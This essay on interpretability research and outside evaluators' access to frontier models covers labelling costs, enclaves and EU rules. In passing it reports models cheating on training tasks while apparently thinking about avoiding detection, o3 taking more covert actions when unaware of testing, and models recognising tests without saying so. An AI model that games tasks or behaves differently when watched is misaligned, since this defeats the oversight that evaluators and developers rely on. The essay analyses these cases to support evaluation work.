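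Neel Nanda began his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected that it was being tested, which concerned one behaviour of one model. His team didn't stop making dictionaries altogether, and it released *Gemma Scope 2* the same month.

Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team's main focus was historically to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at other levels of abstraction.

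Neither team gives cost as a leading reason. The Google DeepMind post opens with usefulness and measurable progress. Lindsey starts with the need for interpretability in current safety work and then turns to monitoring. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading a model's written reasoning may catch fewer faults. Lindsey also sees a growing need to investigate why models have misbehaved, after incidents that included attacks on real systems.

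Cost may still have been a factor, since Anthropic's researchers had earlier said that searching for every latent was untenable without better algorithms. But a labelling bill of $92,000, or even a few million dollars, is small for either company, so a cheaper explainer alone probably wouldn't persuade them to return to full decomposition.

The new priorities change which computing demands matter. Neither monitoring nor investigating a single incident requires a label for every latent in the model. Monitoring has to run on every token but may need only a few well-tested latents, neurons or classifiers. An investigation into one incident covers only a few transcripts, so generating 500 tokens per activation is practical.

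## Who can run this work on frontier models?

In practice, only the developer of a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6 can label its internals, because developers don't release the activations. Anyone can download an open-weight model and do the same work on it. By the estimate below, a university group could train a modest dictionary for one layer of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and explain every latent in it for about $6,000 in computing.

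A labelling project needs:

- the subject model's weights, or an interface that returns its activations
- enough chips to run the model
- a trained dictionary, or the means to train one
- tokens for the explainer and scorer
- permission to publish the results

Tokens are the easiest of these to get, since any group can buy them from a provider. A group that explains neurons doesn't need a dictionary, but it still needs the weights. The table shows what each kind of organisation usually has.

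| Group | Closed frontier models | Largest open models | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of closed models | Everything, for their own models | Everything | Willingness to publish |
| Goodfire and similar companies | Outputs | Weights and chips | Access |
| Universities and non-profit groups | Outputs | Weights, but seldom enough chips | Access and chips |
| Government institutes and independent evaluators | Outputs, sometimes before release or with fewer safeguards | Weights | Developers' consent |

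### What closed developers publish

Anthropic has published selected latents from Claude 3 Sonnet, attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku and findings from its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI has published selected GPT-4 latents. Neither company has released the dictionaries themselves. Neuronpedia hosts an OpenAI dictionary, but it is for GPT-2 small.

Readers can compare a published explanation with the passages beside it, but those passages are weak evidence because the developer chose them, and readers can't test the latent on new text or count its false alarms.

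Outsiders can check some claims about behaviour more easily. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and their descriptions of its activations suggested that it already planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the new rhyme matched the edit. An outsider can confirm that Claude tends to end the couplet with "rabbit", but can't repeat the edit, which is the evidence that the plan caused the rhyme.

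Outsiders can't even check the behaviour if it occurred in a version that never went on sale. The unexplained switches into Russian and Arabic happened in early training versions of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports another such case: Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task while its activations suggested that it was thinking about avoiding detection.

The methods are much easier to check than the findings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and autoencoders for several open models. Lindsey and colleagues report that several groups rebuilt the attribution-graph method and reproduced many of the original results, mostly on models with one to four billion parameters. The behaviours they found were often less "exciting" than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. These replications are good evidence that the method works, but they can't confirm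 what Anthropic found in Haiku.

### Shared resources for open models

Outsiders depend heavily on a few free resources, and developers of closed models supply many of them. Google trained the *Gemma Scope* dictionaries, and Anthropic trained the natural language autoencoders that Neuronpedia hosts. Neuronpedia's funders include Anthropic, Open Philanthropy and the Long Term Future Fund.

Neuronpedia offers more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and related data. In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) count over 64 million latents for *Gemma Scope 2* alone. In late January, they expected to finish uploading its data and explanations by 14 February, about two months after Google released the collection. In November, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models and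 1.3 million explanations from the community.

Llama 3.3 70B appears to be the largest model on Neuronpedia with a public dictionary. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes the dictionary's release. Neuronpedia also lists the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but a listed model may not have a dictionary, because the site also hosts lenses and other tools.

Researchers without their own computing hardware can use two natural language autoencoders through Neuronpedia, one for Gemma 3 27B and one for Llama 3.3 70B. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) gives the default limit as 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens. At that rate, reading every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take more than five hours. The default limit is enough to try out an idea, and researchers can ask for a higher one.

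The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a remote service run by Northeastern University, provides access to models too large for a university's own machines. A researcher writes code that reads or changes activations at chosen layers, and the service runs it while the model processes a prompt. The largest models on its list are DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B.

NDIF's hardware is modest by industry standards. It has one machine with eight Nvidia H200 chips and six machines with four older A40s each. The H200 machine's memory works out to about 1.1 TB, enough for either of the two largest models but not both at once. The US National Science Foundation funded the project with a $9 million grant. The service is free, but according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, users need a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Anyone with their own chips can use the software, NNsight.

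Both models came out in January 2025 or earlier, and Neuronpedia lists no dictionary for either. A group that wanted labelled latents from them would have to train its own dictionary.

### What could a university group cover?

Kimi K3 was the largest known open-weight model when Moonshot AI released it in July 2026. It has 93 layers and uses 104 billion parameters on each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. SemiAnalysis reports that its weights are in a four-bit format, so they take up about 1.5 TB. They are too large for NDIF's H200 machine but would fit on three rented machines with eight H100s each. Renting those would cost $66 an hour, or about $1,600 a day, at the October price of $2.74 per chip-hour.

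The next table estimates what a group would pay to cover one layer or all 93. It assumes:

- 262,000 latents per layer, as in the wider *Gemma Scope 2* dictionaries
- 3 billion tokens of training text, as Goodfire used for Kimi K2
- chips running at a fifth of full speed, which is about what Goodfire reached
- a residual stream 7,168 wide, as in Kimi K2
- for all 93 layers, dictionaries trained about ten layers at a time, so that the model processes the text ten times

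| | One layer | All 93 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model on the training text | $4,700 | $47,000 |
| Training the dictionaries | $500 | $48,000 |
| Finding activation examples | $60 | $160 |
| Full job on Haiku 5.5 | $680 | $63,000 |
| Total | $6,000 | $160,000 |

A real project would cost more, because the team would also pay for chips while fixing bugs and repeating failed runs. Keeping the three machines for two weeks would cost about $22,000. Many university groups could afford one layer at that price, but few could afford all 93 without a dedicated grant.

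Storage needn't add much to the cost. Saving the activations would take about 43 TB per layer, but the group could instead train on them as the model produces them. Lindsey and colleagues recommend keeping only a small buffer of a million or more tokens and refilling it constantly. They also found that skipping the usual shuffling barely affected the finished dictionary, although it made training less stable.

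Using the model through an API would return text without activations, and it would cost almost twice as much as running the model on rented chips. In July, Willison (2026) found that most providers charged $3 per million input tokens for Kimi K3, which comes to $9,000 for 3 billion tokens. The licence wouldn't stop the group from running the model, because the restriction Willison quotes applies to companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months.

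The more serious limit is that such a dictionary would capture little. If the frequency rule that Templeton and colleagues found for Claude 3 Sonnet also holds for Kimi K3, a concept would have to appear about once in 262,000 tokens to have an even chance of getting its own latent. Training a dictionary with 34 million latents for one layer would cost roughly $0.3 million if the chips ran at full speed and $1.5 million if they ran at a fifth of it, assuming 65 billion tokens of text (scaled up from OpenAI's GPT-4 run).

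Even the newer methods don't make it practical for a university to interpret all of Kimi K3. The model's experts work in a compressed space 3,584 numbers wide, so each neuron has fewer weights and there are more neurons, about 260 million by calculation. Running the full job on both poles of every neuron would cost about $1.4 million with Haiku 5.5, or about $15,000 for a typical layer. Training a natural language autoencoder would be even harder, because conventional training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The verbaliser alone would need about 45 TB, the memory of 560 H100s. A university would have to train a small set of added weights instead, or use a smaller subject model.

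### Can open models stand in for closed ones?

Open models are now nearly as capable as closed ones. In July, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* placed Kimi K3 just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks.

This makes open models good substitutes for studying how labelling scales. Researchers can use them to find out, for example, whether explanations get worse in very large models or whether neurons stay readable. The results may be more useful than a closed developer's, because other groups can repeat the experiments.

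Another company's model is a poor substitute for auditing a particular product. The language-switching fault in Opus 4.6 came from faulty training data, so auditors couldn't have found it by studying another company's model, even one with similar benchmark scores. They also couldn't expect a dictionary for Kimi K3 to work on Claude.

The public tools are also much further behind the frontier than the public models are. Llama 3.3 70B dates from December 2024. Neuronpedia has dictionaries for newer models, such as Qwen3.5 27B, but the open model Kimi K3 has about 100 times as many parameters. Most outside work on labelled latents is therefore still done on models that are either two years old or far smaller than the best open ones. More funding could close this gap, because the weights are already public.

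### The case for deeper access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access. Black-box access means sending prompts and reading the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds limited internal data, such as some activations or the probabilities of output tokens. White-box access includes all activations and the ability to fine-tune the model. Other authors define these levels differently, and some count any access to activations as white-box.

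Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* summarises Casper and colleagues' general argument from 2024 that evaluators who understand how a model reached an output can give stronger assurances than those who see only the output. A model that behaves well for the wrong reason may stop doing so when conditions change. Access to internals also makes it easier to find inputs that cause failures.

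The argument has since become more urgent, because models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI's o3. Removing reasoning about being tested from the model's written thoughts raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. A test that o3 recognised would therefore have made it look safer than it was.

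That experiment required permission to edit the model's reasoning, which ordinary customers don't have, but it didn't require access to activations. Activations matter when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write that down. In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of unwritten suspicion in 6.5% of cases and written suspicion in only 0.8%. An evaluator who reads only the model's reasoning can't estimate the 6.5% figure.

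Apollo Research proposes that if a developer's own safety tests used activations, or suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, outside evaluators should get equivalent access unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from such a rule. But the rule is fairly modest, because developers would have to share only the kinds of access that their own staff found useful.

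Apollo's work on Claude Opus 4.6 illustrates the problem. Apollo received one early version on 24 January and another on the 26th, according to a passage from Anthropic's system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. The model wrote that it might be in a test so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because those experiments would have taken too long, according to a passage quoted by miclchen in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Anthropic could also study the same model's activations. More time might have helped Apollo as much as deeper access would have.

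Most of these proposals would support simpler tools than a labelled dictionary. With a few thousand activations, an evaluator can train a classifier for something specific, such as whether the model represents a prompt as a likely test. Labelled latents would help more in finding faults that nobody thought to look for, but they require far more data.

### Why developers hold back

Developers mainly fear that outsiders will leak or steal something valuable. Charnock and colleagues cite work showing that output token probabilities can reveal a model's hidden width. Activations would reveal it immediately, because the width is the length of each activation vector. Evaluators often work with several companies, so they could also accidentally carry design ideas between them. Evaluators who can fine-tune a model or study its safety filters may learn how to get around its protections.

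Deeper access also takes staff time, because someone has to set up the system, monitor it and answer questions in the busy weeks before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a dedicated contact person. They think developers can also manage the security risks with temporary accounts, logs, confidentiality agreements and on-site rooms. Much of their evidence comes from other industries. It shows that companies can let auditors see secrets, but not that the same safeguards would protect a file that a thief could copy once and keep using.

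Automated labelling makes the security problem harder because it involves so much data. In the Kimi K3 example, training a dictionary for one layer takes 43 TB of activations, almost 30 times the size of the model's weights. A developer that limits outgoing data tightly enough to prevent theft of the weights would also prevent an evaluator from copying the activations to its own computers.

### Running the pipeline beside the weights

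An evaluator could get around this by training the dictionary and writing the explanations on the developer's side, then exporting only the explanations and their scores. The explanations for 262,000 latents would take up only about 30 MB. The explainer and scorer would also have to run on the developer's side, or the evaluator would have to send activating passages to another company.

*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a system that could support this. It uses a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose contents even its operator can't read. The developer puts in the weights, and the evaluator puts in the tests. The hardware gives both sides cryptographic proof of which program ran, and only the agreed results leave the enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells such enclaves.

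In a trial, the think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with eight H200s. The researchers captured activations with vllm-lens, a free tool from the UK AI Security Institute. The work ran 33% to 38% slower inside the enclave than outside it.

That figure doesn't include the larger slowdown from vllm-lens itself. A processor normally records the hundreds of operations needed to produce a token and then replays them with a single command. Replaying skips the code that copies out activations, so vllm-lens turns recording off and sends each operation separately. In a breakdown apparently measured on another model, a task took 0.445 seconds in normal use with recording on, 1.567 seconds with the tool, and 2.168 seconds with the tool inside an enclave, almost five times as long as normal use.

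The slowdown should be smaller for activation collection because it processes long passages at once instead of producing tokens one by one. Even at five times the cost, running Kimi K3 on the training text for one layer would come to about $24,000, so speed probably isn't what prevents outside labelling. The trial shows that the approach is feasible, but it used an open model, so it isn't evidence that any closed developer would accept it.

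Other proposals divide the work in similar ways. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes combining enclaves with a standard interface for internal signals and a controlled process for exporting results. Bau Lab designed NNsight so that researchers could experiment on a model without its weights, and a closed developer could in principle offer a similar service. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still need all parties online at the same time and must become more efficient at large computations.

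*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that most research on access has overlooked evaluators' privacy. A developer that sees the tests in advance could train the model to pass them. An enclave protects both sides' privacy, which is its main advantage over letting evaluators work on the developer's ordinary machines.

### What do the rules require?

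The most specific text is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models. Companies that sign it must give evaluation teams adequate access to models that pose systemic risks, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits" and written reasoning. They must also provide enough computing power and time. The code describes 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. The same terms apply to independent external evaluators.

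A company can avoid sharing activations in several ways. It can cite the words "as appropriate" to argue that an evaluation doesn't need them. It doesn't have to use external evaluators if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if a proper search finds nobody qualified. The code also calls for companies to restrict access to unreleased weights and suggests limiting the rate of outputs, which gives them a security reason to refuse large exports of activations. The code doesn't mention dictionaries or labels.

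Charnock and colleagues interpret the code's "state of the art" standard as corresponding to grey-box access, which would include some activations, but they expect the standards to change. The code is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission's powers to enforce the Act, including by demanding access to a model, began on 2 August 2026.

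### Has an outside evaluator had activations?

No public report seems to describe an outside evaluator receiving activations from a closed frontier model. This may have happened without being reported, because evaluators sign confidentiality agreements and system cards rarely describe access in detail. Ivanov, for example, could only guess that Apollo didn't have white-box access to Opus 4.6.

The best-documented arrangements go beyond ordinary API access in other ways. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, tested several versions of Anthropic's safety filters before release. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has assessed models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5. It accepts no payment for this work, but companies have supplied access and tokens,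 according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. A similar arrangement could cover the cost of running the explainer model.

All of this depends on the developers' consent, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out, and they can withdraw it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic didn't give the UK institute pre-release access to Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the first time it had left the institute out. Similar US organisations did get access. The institute has since published results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

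Even with activations, evaluators would need more time than they often get. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 24 H100s, the one-layer project for Kimi K3 would take about three days to run the text, eight hours to train the dictionary, and nearly two more days to explain and test the latents at Anthropic's highest standard rate limit. That is about five days if no run fails. The 20 business days in the EU code would then leave about three weeks to use the explanations in an investigation.
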